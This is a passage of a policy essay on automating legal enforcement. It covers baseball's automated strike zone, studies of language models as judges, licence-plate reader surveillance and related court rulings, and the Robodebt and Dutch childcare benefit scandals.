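Exceptions are harder to encode than thresholds because the programmer has to think of them first. Hartzog and colleagues quote Plato's *Statesman* to explain that no programmer can foresee every exception, because people and their actions differ too much for any simple rule to suit everyone at all times. Speeding is one of the easier offences to automate because it is usually a strict-liability offence, so a driver can be guilty without intending to speed or knowing about it. In 2013, the researchers doubted that anyone could automate laws that depend on a person's state of mind.

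Madrid's school rules include an exception for *force majeure*. The term covers abnormal and unforeseeable circumstances outside a person's control, whose consequences the person could not have avoided even with all due care. A programmer cannot list unforeseeable events in advance, so s(LAW), a program built by Arias and colleagues, leaves such questions open. It applies the parts of the rules that allow no choice. Where the rules allow a choice, it lists the lawful options, with reasons in ordinary language, and an official picks one.

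Schools, for example, may award a few points for "other circumstances", such as being the child of a former pupil, but not to favour a religion or a high IQ. If a family sues, a judge can check whether it really lived near the school and whether the school stayed within the law, but cannot replace the school's lawful choice with another. According to Arias and colleagues, most Spanish legal scholars reject fully automated decisions wherever an official has discretion.

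Arias and colleagues imagine a care home for the elderly that awards 90 percent of its points based on applicants' income and health and lets a team of professionals award the other 10 percent. This design keeps some of the discretion that Sparks and Jayaram want to abolish, but limits it. Unlike a driver stopped at the roadside, applicants would know in advance how much an official's opinion could matter.

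A program becomes rigid when it treats a case nobody foresaw as an ordinary one. It could instead pass the case to a person, but only if it could detect that the case was unusual and the agency paid someone to review it. Copyright filters on video platforms, for example, often remove lawful material along with the unlawful, because fair use, the American exception for purposes such as criticism and parody, depends on context. Surden proposed making it as easy to appeal a removal as to request one.

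### Seven years of balls and strikes

Baseball provides an unusually thorough test of turning a clear rule into code. When a batter does not swing at a pitch, an umpire decides whether the ball passed through the strike zone, an invisible box over home plate. If it did, the pitch is a strike, which counts against the batter. Otherwise it is a "ball", which counts in the batter's favour. Major League Baseball, the top North American league, began testing an automated system for these calls in 2019. Wang, Kamino and colleagues (2026), in *Inside Baseball*, interviewed seven league officials and eleven fans to find out why it took seven years to settle how the system should work.

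The system does not enforce the zone in the rulebook:

| | Rulebook | Automated system |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Midpoint between the shoulders and the top of the trousers, in batting stance | 53.5% of standing height |
| Bottom | Just below the kneecap, in batting stance | 27% of standing height |
| Shape | Three-dimensional box over the plate | Flat plane above the middle of the plate |

The league bases the strike zone on height partly for technical reasons. Batters crouch in different ways, and the tracking system had no measurement point between the hip joint and the shoulder. The league tried a zone based on stance in 2023, found the data too unreliable, and went back to height.

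The exact percentages have more to do with entertainment. Fans wanted more action, so the league looked for a zone that would lead to more hits. A smaller zone reduced strikeouts, but it also let more batters walk to first base without hitting the ball. Over the years the league tried setting the top of the zone between 51 and 56 percent of the batter's height. For a batter six feet tall, that range is 3.6 inches, more than the width of a baseball.

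The flat shape comes from custom. A curveball can drop so sharply that it clips the rulebook's box but looks like a miss. It is a strike under the rulebook, but umpires usually call it a ball. Players complained when the first version of the system followed the rulebook. The league replaced the box with a plane at the front of the plate, and later moved the plane to the middle, so that the machine would call curveballs roughly as umpires did. The league had switched from what Pound called the law in books to what he called the law in action.

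The league also decided against letting the machine make every call. In a 2024 league survey, only 8 percent of players and coaches and 23 percent of fans wanted full automation, while 38 and 30 percent preferred umpires alone. The most popular choice, at 54 and 47 percent, was a challenge system, in which an umpire calls every pitch and a team can appeal to the machine until two of its challenges have failed. Teams in the top minor league challenged about four pitches a game in 2024, roughly 1 percent of all pitches. The major league adopted the challenge system for every regular-season game in 2026.

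The survey is a poor guide to what people want from the police. One argument for keeping umpires is that catchers can go on "framing" pitches, moving subtly so that a near miss looks like a strike. Fans admire this as an art. The closest equivalent in traffic enforcement is charming an officer out of a ticket, which Sparks and Jayaram hope to eliminate. Still, the trials show that people can reject a machine for enforcing the written rule too faithfully.

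Wang and colleagues conclude that enforcement technology should count as the rule itself, not as an approximation of it. This describes a batter's experience well but goes too far for law. If the machine were the rule, it could never be wrong, and a driver ticketed by a faulty radar would have no defence. A baseball league can treat the two as the same because it controls both the rulebook and the machine. A city that adjusted its cameras to raise revenue, as the league adjusted its zone to please fans, would be changing a law it may have no authority to change.

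The distinction also matters for testing. League officials put the tracking system's median error at 0.17 inches, and fans trust it partly because a ten-second animation shows them the ball and the zone. But the animation shows the machine's zone, so fans can't see how far that zone differs from the one in the rulebook. An agency testing a speed camera likewise has to check both that the radar is accurate and that the threshold is the one the law requires. It has to recheck the threshold whenever someone updates the software or amends the law.

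### What language models change

Most of these difficulties come from having to spell out the rule in advance. An agency can instead give a large language model the text of a standard and a description of what happened, and ask whether the driver took reasonable care. The model can recognise that a driver edged past a red light to make way for an ambulance, even if nobody thought to list ambulances. The practical reason for preferring rules to standards is therefore much weaker than it was in 2013.

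Researchers disagree about how well these models judge. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a test that earlier researchers had given to 31 American federal judges. The test was an invented appeal in a war-crimes case, with versions that varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether precedent supported the lower court. The model followed precedent regardless of sympathy, while the judges mostly responded to sympathy rather than precedent. Posner and Saran called the model a formalist, and their prompts failed to make it behave more like the judges. Their 2026 follow-up, with a newer model and a different case, again found that the model kept closer to the law than judges did.

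Jonathan Choi, another law professor, got less reassuring results in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025). When he asked models to interpret legal language, their answers depended heavily on how he phrased the question, which model he used and how he processed the output.

The two findings are compatible, because a model could always be unaffected by a defendant's charm and still interpret a disputed word differently when someone rephrases the question. They call for different responses. Sensitivity to wording is plainly a defect, and an agency can measure it by giving a model the same case in a hundred different wordings. It may shrink as models improve, and the models in both 2025 studies are now well behind the best.

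It is less clear whether formalism is a defect. Anyone who values non-domination should welcome a judge who ignores how likeable the defendant is, though people worried about inflexibility will want the judge to notice when a law produces a cruel result. The judges in the experiment may have been responding to such a result, or they may only have favoured a war criminal because they found him more likeable. Building a more capable model would not settle how much sympathy a court should show.

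Language models are also less consistent than older software. Hartzog and colleagues assumed in 2015 that an automated system responds to the same input in the same way every time. Wang and colleagues point out that when a generative model enforces a rule, the rule becomes probabilistic and unstable. Using a model doesn't remove the programmer's choices either, because somebody still picks the model, writes the prompt and decides which facts go into the description. If the camera's report leaves out the ambulance, the model cannot take it into account.

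### Commands for one person at a time

The legal scholars Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett predict that microdirectives, commands that a machine gives to one person for one situation, will replace both rules and standards. Schneier on Security's *AI and Microdirectives* credits advances in surveillance, communications and data analysis with making this possible.

For speed limits, the lawmaker might aim to minimise the combined harm from crashes and lost time. The machine would estimate a particular driver's risk of crashing at each speed, given the road and the weather. It would then set the limit at the speed above which the additional expected injuries would outweigh the time saved. Rain would lower the limit, and a badly injured passenger on the way to hospital would raise it.

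In *Personalized Law* (2021), Omri Ben-Shahar and Ariel Porat defend the related idea of letting legal duties vary with the person as well as the situation. A skilled driver might have a higher speed limit than a less skilled one on the same road at the same time.

In principle, this avoids the rigidity of rules because the machine makes a new rule for every case. It also removes the uncertainty of standards because a number on the dashboard is immediately clear.

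But the driver cannot know on Monday what the limit will be on Tuesday. People use published rules to plan, to check whether an official has treated them correctly, and to argue about whether the rules are good. Under microdirectives, the only fixed text would be the law's goal. If one driver's limit is 51.2 mph and a neighbour's is 54, neither can tell whether the difference reflects skill, age, something in their past or a mistake. Publishing the program would help if it used a simple formula, but not much if it were a learned model. Günther's worry about moral judgment applies here too, since a driver who follows the dashboard rarely has to think about how to drive carefully.

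Someone would still have to make the hardest policy choice, which is how many hours of drivers' time are worth one life. The machine cannot trade crashes against lost time without that number. Legislators rarely want to set it, and if they do not, a programmer will have to. Changing it slightly would alter every driver's duties overnight, without a vote on any speed limit.

Microdirectives also require a great deal of information. To set one driver's speed limit, the machine needs data on who is driving, how well they drive, perhaps how tired they are, and whether the passenger in the back seat is really injured. A city can put up a 55 mph sign without any information about individual drivers.

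## How violations are detected, and when detection becomes panoptic

To penalise speeding, a city has to find out which cars were speeding and who owns them. The design of the system determines how much else the city learns about drivers.

Number-plate readers, cameras that photograph passing vehicles and turn their plates into searchable text, show how far detection can go. The largest American supplier is Flock Safety. The news site Common Dreams reports an American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) estimate that 80,000 to 100,000 Flock devices make more than 20 billion scans a month. More than 5,000 law-enforcement agencies use them. *Police using AI to flag 'suspicious' drivers who haven't broken law* (Greenwood, 2026) cites a later ACLU figure of about 120,000 cameras.

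### From a photograph to a flag

Detection has five steps: sensing, identification, linking, retention and flagging. Cameras do the sensing. Richmond's red-light cameras photograph only cars that enter the intersection on red, while a plate reader photographs every car that passes.

Software reads the plate, and police can look up the registered owner. This identifies the car and only indirectly its driver. The software also makes mistakes. In February 2026, a Flock camera in Sherwood, Arkansas, misread an SUV's plate, and officers held a couple at gunpoint while their six-week-old baby sat alone in the back, according to *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026) by the Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns against warrantless use of plate readers. At this scale, if only one scan in a million produced a false match with a wanted car, police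 would receive 20,000 false alerts a month.

Each license plate record ties a plate number to a date, time and precise place (Papers, Please!, *Flock expands pre-crime policing from air travel to road travel*, 2025). A single record shows only that a car was on a certain road, but linking a few dozen can show where its driver sleeps, works and prays. Flock lets police departments share their records with others across the country (Stanley, *I’m Hearing About More Pushback Against Flock*, 2025). Its software can also pick out cars that often travel together. The company's newest system can search plate records alongside arrest records, case files and personal data bought from brokers (Stanley, *Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over*, 2026).

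How long records are kept determines how far back anyone can look. *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026) describes a single search by an Oklahoma deputy that returned a month of one car's movements, with more than fifty sightings in several states. Slashdot's *AI Watches Millions of Cars and Tells Cops* reports that county police in New York State searched 1.6 billion records covering two years. With stored records, police can choose someone today and look up where that person was last month, so they no longer have to decide in advance whom to follow.

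The last step, flagging, picks out records for an officer's attention. The simplest method compares each plate with a "hot list" of stolen or wanted cars. A newer method looks for patterns in how people travel.

### Looking for a known car and generating suspicion

A search for a stolen car starts from a reported theft, and the computer checks whether each passing car is the missing one. Looking up the past movements of a murder suspect's car also starts from a crime, though it reveals a good deal of lawful travel. Pattern analysis starts from everyone's travel and produces suspects before anyone has reported a crime. Stanley, of the ACLU, calls this a change from investigating suspicion to generating it.

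Grace Knowles, a woman in her twenties from northern Virginia, told Stanley about a stop in September 2025. She was on a road trip and had left New Orleans that morning for Florida. An officer pulled her over, said she had been in the left lane too long, and asked for proof of where she had been. She showed him a pamphlet from a whiskey museum. The officer relaxed, told her he was with the FBI, and said her plate had shown "suspicious travel patterns". He then showed her a map of the United States with circles where cameras had photographed her car.

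The officer had also treated a gap in the camera network as evidence against her. He said he had suspected her of lying about New Orleans because his system showed no sightings there.

Stanley relies on Knowles's account of the conversation and does not identify the software. Other cases are better documented. A Texas salesman named Schott drove from Houston to Carrizo Springs and back the next day. Federal agents alerted local police, and a Bexar County deputy stopped him for supposedly drifting over a lane line. Reason's *Mass Surveillance Is Powering a New Era of Pretextual Traffic Stops* (2025), drawing on an Associated Press investigation, reports that the tip came through a WhatsApp group in which state and federal officers discussed vehicles they found suspicious. In September 2026, a federal jury found the county liable. *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked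 traffic stop case* (Putman, 2026) reports that the verdict was based on evidence that the lane violation never happened and that the stop followed a county policy or custom.

The missing lane violation mattered because, under the Supreme Court's 1996 decision in *Whren v. United States*, an officer who sees a real traffic violation may stop the car whatever the officer's motive. If Schott had touched the line, the stop would probably have been lawful. On a road like Van Doren's Maryland motorway, where nearly everyone exceeds the limit, an officer seldom needs to invent a violation. The gap between law in books and law in action gives police a lawful way to stop drivers whom a computer has flagged. Here automation guides an officer's discretion towards particular drivers rather than replacing it, as Sparks and Jayaram hope it will.

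Flock presents its pattern tools as a way to catch serious criminals. Greenwood describes one, Multi-State Insights, which alerts police when a suspect vehicle turns up in several states. The company says it helps uncover human trafficking, drug trafficking and organised retail theft. Flock says its technology supported more than a million investigations and incidents in 2025. In its customer survey, over 40 percent of respondents said the technology had played a part in recovering at least half of the stolen vehicles found in their area.

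These figures come from the company and its customers, and "supported" could cover anything from a decisive lead to a routine look-up. They are also of little use in judging pattern alerts, because a stolen car is a known crime. The research that defenders cite has the same limitation. *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* (Tokson, 2026) mentions studies suggesting that plate readers can reduce car theft.

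People outside the agencies cannot easily tell how common pattern-based stops are. In Reason's *Was It a Coincidental Traffic Stop or AI-Powered Surveillance* (2026), a driver named Ferranti is convinced that an algorithm prompted a stop by a sheriff's office. Joshua Windham, a lawyer at the Institute for Justice, reviewed the records and could not tell whether one had, because they were just as consistent with an officer looking the car up by hand or with a hot-list alert.

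### Why most flags can be wrong

A program can make very few mistakes and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose one screens 10 million people, of whom 1,000 are offenders. If it detects 99 percent of the offenders and falsely flags 0.1 percent of everyone else, it flags 990 offenders and 9,999 people who are not offenders.

| | Offenders | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| People screened | 1,000 | 9,999,000 |
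| Flagged | 990 | 9,999 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,989,001 |

Of the 10,989 people flagged, 990 are offenders, so only about 9 percent of the flags are right. The program wrongly flags only one innocent person in a thousand, but innocent people outnumber offenders by almost ten thousand to one.

Reducing false alarms would make the program's flags much more reliable, while catching more offenders would hardly help. If the program caught all 1,000 offenders but its false alarm rate stayed the same, only 9.1 percent of its flags would be right. If it falsely flagged 0.01 percent of innocent people, about half of its flags would be right. For nine in ten to be right, it could falsely flag only about one innocent person in 91,000.

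A flag that is right 9 percent of the time is still informative, since a flagged person is 900 times as likely to be an offender as a person chosen at random. That may well justify a closer look at a file, but it is a weak reason to search someone's car at the roadside, because ten of every eleven people searched would be innocent. Stanley describes a driver for a furniture-moving company whom local police stopped at the direction of the Border Patrol. The police found nothing illegal in the truck, but seized thousands of dollars of the driver's own cash and arrested him on suspicion of money laundering.

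A second check can fix the problem if it makes different mistakes from the first. An independent test with the same error rates would leave 980 offenders and only 10 innocent people flagged. Running the travel-pattern program again would not help, because it would flag the same salesman for the same trip. An officer's questions are supposed to be the independent test, but the officer who stopped Knowles had already seen the flag and judged her answers by it.

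Hot-list alerts also produce false alarms, but an officer can often catch them by comparing the plate with the list. An officer has no comparably quick way to check whether a pattern of travel is suspicious. Sometimes the officer does not even know what evidence a flag is based on. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes testimony about ELITE, software that helps American immigration officers choose addresses to raid and gives each address a confidence score. An officer who had used it to select a raid did not know what evidence its recommendations came from.

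The rates in the example are invented. The ACLU claims, according to Greenwood, that less than 1 percent of scanned vehicles have any link to wrongdoing, but this is a base rate and doesn't measure how often flags are wrong. Measuring that would require counting the stops that followed a flag and the offences they uncovered. Pretextual stops make this count unreliable because the official record lists a lane violation as the reason. Officers' impressions can't replace the count, since successes are easier to remember than the drivers who were let go. The officer who stopped Knowles, for example, told her about people his team had caught with large sums of money.

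### Six conditions for panoptic observation

The word "panoptic" is useful only if some systems fail to qualify. Six conditions can be checked for any system, and Richmond's red-light cameras and a national network of plate readers come out very differently:

| Condition | What to check | Richmond's red-light cameras | Networked plate readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | How much of a person's movement the system records | Violations at a few intersections | Every passage, at up to 120,000 cameras |
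| Identifiability | Whose names the records lead to | Owners of cars that ran a red light | Owners of any car |
| Linkage | Whether someone can join records from different places | State law largely limits pictures to the violation | Yes, across departments and states |
| Retention | How long the records last | Deleted if no summons follows in ten business days | A month in one case, two years in another |
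| One-way visibility | Whether people can tell when and by whom they are watched | Conspicuous signs near the intersection | Some agencies keep locations secret |
| Reuse | Whether records serve purposes other than the original one | State law largely forbids it | Common |

Coverage is still the weakest point of the plate-reader networks. Fifty sightings in a month is fewer than two a day. Google's Location History, the phone service at issue in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), recorded an average of 720 locations a day, to within about twenty metres. A plate reader also cannot track people once they leave the car. But a few sightings outside a clinic or a union office can reveal more than many sightings elsewhere, and drivers who do not know where the cameras are cannot choose to avoid them.

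A driver may be able to find the camera. In San Francisco, stickers from a privacy campaign called DeFlock warn people that one is nearby. But the driver cannot see who searches the records afterwards, or why, and people tend to overlook this part of one-way visibility. Knowles found out only because an officer chose to show her. According to Laperruque, the real reasons for such stops have emerged only through drivers' questions and court proceedings.

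A completely secret system would not be panoptic, though, because Foucault's prisoners had to know about the tower. Drivers who have never heard of plate readers will not change their behaviour because of them, however many plates the police record.

Reuse makes the other conditions more worrying because people cannot predict what their records will count as evidence of. In May 2025, Texas authorities searched 83,000 plate readers, including cameras in states where abortion is legal, for a woman who they said had given herself an abortion. The sheriff said her family feared she would bleed to death and that the search was for her safety. That may be true, but the same search would have worked just as well for a prosecution. The Daily Economy's *He Wrote an Op-Ed. Then Police Tracked Him* recounts how a Kansas police chief used plate readers to track a man who had written a critical newspaper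 article. Local officers have also run national searches on behalf of immigration authorities. The Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) lists more than 100 incidents, including officers stalking romantic partners. The list cannot show how often abuse occurs because it includes only cases that came to light.

The two columns differ largely in whether a system keeps records only of violations. A speed camera's radar measures every car, but the system doesn't need to keep records of those within the limit. Each of Richmond's cameras issues about 60 citations a day, while the ACLU estimates that a Flock plate reader makes nearly 7,000 scans a day. The plate reader therefore creates about a hundred times as many records, almost all of them about people who have done nothing wrong.

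Because Richmond's cameras keep only violations, police cannot use them to find out which cars passed a school the day before a child disappeared. An intermediate design checks each plate against a hot list and quickly discards those that don't match. New Hampshire's statute on plate readers, for example, requires police to delete a reading within three minutes unless it leads to an arrest, a citation or a wanted or missing person. Police can still find a stolen car as it drives past, but they cannot reconstruct anyone's movements over the past month. This protection depends on the rule staying in place, because a change of settings could make the same cameras keep everything, a risk Zittrain warned of with connected devices in general.

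### Whether people behave as though watched

These conditions describe a system and don't establish whether people living under it give up lawful conduct. The evidence on such chilling effects is mixed.

The best-known study is *Chilling Effects*, which the legal scholar Jonathon Penney published in 2016. Penney counted monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as al-Qaeda and dirty bombs, before and after June 2013, when newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's documents about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Views had been rising and stood at about 3.0 million a month just before the revelations. Within two months they fell to about 2.2 million, and they did not return to their earlier trend.

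Reading an encyclopedia is lawful, so it is the kind of behaviour a chilling effect would suppress. But everyone learned about the surveillance at once, so there was no comparable group of readers who had not heard of it. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may also have raised interest in terrorism shortly before the count began to fall. Penney later surveyed more than 1,200 American internet users, and about six in ten said that government surveillance would make them less likely to speak or write about certain topics online, though their actual behaviour may differ.

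*Privacy Behaviors After Snowden*, a 2015 study of the same events by the computer scientist Sören Preibusch, found a much smaller effect. Public interest in privacy rose only briefly, and people's privacy habits hardly changed. The two results do not quite contradict each other, because avoiding an article about dirty bombs takes no effort, while adopting new privacy software does.

Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek tested whether people react differently to being monitored by an algorithm than by a person. Their 2024 paper, *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy and increased resistance*, reports four experiments with 107, 157, 117 and 814 participants. Some recalled surveillance from their own lives, others came up with ideas while a person or an algorithm supposedly monitored them, and the largest group imagined working in a call centre. In three of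 the experiments, people under algorithmic surveillance felt they had less autonomy than people under human surveillance. In both idea-generating experiments, they also performed worse. The perceived loss of autonomy was smaller when the researchers described the monitoring as a way to help people improve instead of a way to judge them.

This is in tension with Sparks and Jayaram's expectation that people will be freer under a machine than under an official, but it does not refute it, because people can feel less free without being less free. The experiments also concern work and evaluation, not policing. Police cameras rarely give people helpful feedback, which suggests that the less favourable results are the relevant ones, but no participant risked a fine or an arrest.

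Psychologists have had trouble reproducing the finding that pictures of eyes make people more generous. In a 2006 experiment in a university coffee room, people put nearly three times as much money in an honesty box when a picture of eyes hung above it. *Artificial surveillance cues do not increase generosity* (Northover and colleagues, 2017) pooled later experiments and found no overall effect. However, a 2019 review by Dear, Dutton and Fox found that pictures of eyes reduce antisocial behaviour such as littering and theft. Because a picture cannot report anyone to the police, these mixed results do not show that real surveillance has no effect. They do count against the idea that people automatically behave better whenever something reminds them of being watched.

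The most direct evidence about traffic cameras comes from drivers' behaviour, and it counts against Foucault's idea that people who might be watched act as though they always are. Drivers brake before a speed camera and accelerate after it, a pattern called the "kangaroo jump". When cameras are visible and in known places, drivers seem to learn where they are. A network with hidden cameras, long data retention and many uses might have a different effect, but studies of Wikipedia readers and imaginary call centres are a weak basis for predicting its size.

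### What American and European law permits

In the United States, the main limit on police surveillance is the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches. If obtaining a piece of information counts as a "search", police generally need a warrant, and a judge may issue one only on probable cause. Traditionally, following a car on public roads is not considered a search, because anyone can see the car.

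The Supreme Court has moved away from this view in stages. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), five justices agreed that tracking a car with a GPS device is a search, because people do not expect the police to record their every movement. *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) extended this reasoning to seven days of phone-company location records. The Court stressed that such records cover everybody and let police trace past movements.

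On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie*. A man had robbed a credit union in Virginia, and the police had no suspect. They obtained a warrant for Google's data on phones within 150 metres of the building during the hour around the robbery. Google supplied anonymous data on 19 users, the officers narrowed these to nine and then three, and Google named those three, including Okello Chatrie. The government argued that obtaining such a short record was not a search. The Court disagreed, reasoning that the Fourth Amendment's protection does not depend on how much information the police take. It left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

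Courts now disagree about what this means for plate readers. In May 2026, an Oklahoma deputy named Freddie Alaniz saw a car with a California plate change lanes without signalling. He searched Flock's national database, stopped the driver, Melisa Kyle, and questioned her about where she had been. He then searched the car and found 91 pounds of methamphetamine, according to TechSpot's *Police are pulling people over*. On 1 October, Judge Sara Hill threw out the evidence. *Oklahoma judge’s Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court’s digital evidence* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Hill relied heavily on *Chatrie* and called the month-long look-up "indiscriminate mass surveillance". Under her ruling, what a search finds cannot justify it afterwards, even when the officer's suspicion was correct, as Alaniz's was.

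In November, Judge Bill Lewis in Alabama reached the opposite conclusion in another case. According to Sanders, Lewis held that a plate reader provides only a snapshot of a car on a public road, and that courts should not speculate about what Flock may be able to do in future. More precedent supports Lewis. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in March 2026 that using a plate reader was not a search, though it ruled before *Chatrie*. Flock says Hill's decision goes against "the overwhelming weight of authority".

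Lewis and Hill disagree partly because Lewis considers each photograph, which reveals little, while Hill considers the whole database, from which an officer can reconstruct a month of someone's life. *Chatrie* supports Hill in holding that even a short extract from a comprehensive record deserves protection, but it supports Lewis to the extent that the Court's reasoning depended on people carrying phones into homes and doctors' offices. In earlier cases, police searches returned anything from two images to 2,500 results, according to *N.D.Ohio*, a digest of a ruling from the federal district court in northern Ohio.

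Even some judges who have sided with the police think the answer could change as networks grow. In *Schmidt v. Norfolk* (2026), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia ruled for the city but agreed with colleagues that more numerous and capable cameras could conceivably change the outcome. That case is on appeal, as is *United States v. Sturdivant*, in which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio called the question "close and difficult". The ACLU and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, filed a joint brief in the *Sturdivant* appeal in November, according to *We're Asking an Appeals Court to Require a Warrant for ALPR Searches* (Crocker, 2026).

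A warrant requirement would affect pattern analysis more than ordinary investigations. Police looking for a murder suspect's car can often show probable cause. They cannot show it for a program that scans every driver's travel for something odd, because the program runs before there is a suspect. Local politics may settle the matter sooner in some places. Tokson reports that more than 80 cities have cancelled or declined to renew plate-reader contracts.

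Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned police from using live remote biometric identification in public places, with narrow exceptions. These systems compare the faces or other bodily features of passers-by with a database in real time. Police may use them to search for missing people and for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use them to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years. National law must permit the use, and a court or independent authority must approve it beforehand. In an emergency, police can start first but must request approval within 24 hours.

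The Act is less strict about identifying people afterwards from stored recordings than about identifying them live. The Supreme Court's reasoning suggests the opposite approach, because the Court regards the ability to look into the past as one of the main dangers of location records. A live system can direct officers to someone still in the street, which may lead to a wrongful arrest if the face match is wrong. Stored recordings let the authorities investigate people nobody was interested in at the time.

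The Act's ban on live biometric identification does not apply to plate readers, because a number plate is not a bodily feature, but European data-protection law does. Another provision, which may come closer to the case of Grace Knowles, prohibits using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime. A hot-list match with a stolen car would easily meet that requirement, but a road trip from Virginia to Oregon, Texas and Louisiana would not.

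## Automatic decisions, wrong penalties and the right to contest them

A flag harms nobody until an agency acts on it. To turn a flag into a penalty, the agency has to connect it to a person, infer that the person broke a rule, send a notice, collect the money and hear any appeal. At each step, the agency can look for mistakes itself or leave that to the person it accuses.

Virginia's red-light law leaves a little of this work to car owners, who have to swear that someone else was driving if they were not. This burden is light, because owners usually know who had their car. Hundreds of thousands of Australians faced a much heavier one, because the evidence they needed was years old or in an employer's files.

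### How Robodebt turned averages into debts

Australians on income support report their earnings every fortnight, and their payments shrink as their earnings rise. The government also gets each person's yearly earnings from the tax office. Parliament of Australia's *Data matching*, a chapter of a Senate inquiry report, explains that when the two figures disagreed, officers used to contact the recipient, and sometimes the employer, to find out when the person had earned the money. In 2009–10, about a quarter of these discrepancies involved people who had been paid the right amount.

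Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, took most of the officers out of this process. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report on six people involved in the scheme, sets out the calculation:

1. Software took a person's yearly earnings from tax records and spread them evenly over the fortnights.
2. It compared this average with the earnings the person had reported for each fortnight.
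3. Where the average was higher, the department invited the person to prove that they had not under-reported.
4. If the person did not prove it, the department demanded money back.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone with a steady salary. But suppose a student earns $1,600 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year and claims no benefit. The student then stops working, truthfully reports no earnings, and receives $550 a fortnight in benefit for the second half. The employer gives the tax office only a yearly total. In this simplified example, a recipient can earn $200 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and loses 50 cents of benefit for each dollar above that.

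| | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | $1,600 | $0 | $20,800 |
| Averaged earnings per fortnight | $800 | $800 | $20,800 |
| Benefit received per fortnight | None | $550 | $7,150 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | None claimed | $250 | $3,250 |
| False debt | None | $300 | $3,900 |

The yearly total and everything the student reported are correct. The debt arises only because averaging moves half the income into months when the student had none. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report for the royal commission into the scheme, explains in The Conversation that averaging works especially badly for students because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

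To clear the debt, the student would need payslips or bank statements that could be five years old, which nobody had told recipients to keep. The department had the legal power to get such records from employers, but it stopped using that power and treated a recipient's silence as grounds for a debt. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* shows that the department could also add a 10 percent penalty automatically, which would bring the student's bill to $4,290. According to the Senate inquiry, many people first learned of a discrepancy from the debt notice, after they had missed their chance to explain it.

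Collection was largely automatic too. The department deducted money from current benefits and seized tax refunds, and software generated most of the seizure notices.

Removing the officers let the department pursue far more people. It had been starting about 20,000 reviews a year, but from November 2016 it started between 10,000 and 20,000 a week. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the judgment that approved the latest compensation, reports that the government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) gives higher counts of 794,000 debts and 526,000 people.

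### Why appeals did not stop it

People could appeal, first within the department and then to a tribunal that charged no fee. The tribunal repeatedly ruled that averaging could not establish a debt. But the government chose not to appeal these rulings, which, as Carney explains, kept them out of public view. A successful appeal cleared only that person's debt, and the software went on producing the same kind of debt for others.

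Carney calculates that only one in 2,000 wrong decisions reached the tribunal, which would be about 400 of the 794,000 debts.

Other checks failed as well. A pilot had suggested that 60 percent of the planned reviews would produce debts that were probably inaccurate. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law. The ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, examined the scheme in 2017 and found it lawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded in 2026 that one senior official, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the ombudsman, and that another, Mark Withnell, had misled colleagues preparing the proposal for cabinet. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated, including Scott Morrison, the responsible minister in early 2015 and later prime minister.

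Officials could have deceived people in this way and averaged their incomes by hand, without a computer. But at 20,000 reviews a year, the same mistake would have affected a small fraction of the people over four years that Robodebt did.

The scheme ended in November 2019, after the government's chief legal adviser found that aspects of averaging broke the law. A first settlement in 2021 paid about $112 million in compensation, on top of refunds. In June 2026, the Federal Court approved another $475 million. Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* reports that this money will go to about 125,000 registered claimants. After $35 million goes to the company that funded the lawsuit, that leaves roughly $3,500 each. Because many documented deaths are connected with Robodebt debts, the settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death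 of someone the scheme had pursued. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* expects payments to claimants who want an individual assessment to start in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

### All or nothing in the Netherlands

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, by contrast, officials did review cases by hand, but parents still had almost no chance of clearing their names.

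The Dutch tax office pays parents an allowance towards childcare. The parliamentary inquiry report *Unprecedented injustice* (Dutch House of Representatives, 2020) traces problems with this allowance to the law governing such benefits, which took effect in 2005. Government advisers had recommended a hardship clause that would let officials depart from the rules in extreme cases. The cabinet refused, effectively arguing that the office had to work like a machine and that exceptions would disrupt it.

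Officials then applied the law in an "all or nothing" way. If a parent had left out a signature or failed to pay part of their own contribution, the office reclaimed the allowance for the whole year. A parent who had received €12,000 and still owed the childminder €300 would have to repay the full €12,000, though it had all been spent on childcare. If officials suspected malice or gross negligence, they refused a personal repayment plan and demanded the debt in 24 equal monthly instalments, or €500 a month in this example. Poorer parents received larger allowances, so they generally faced larger debts.

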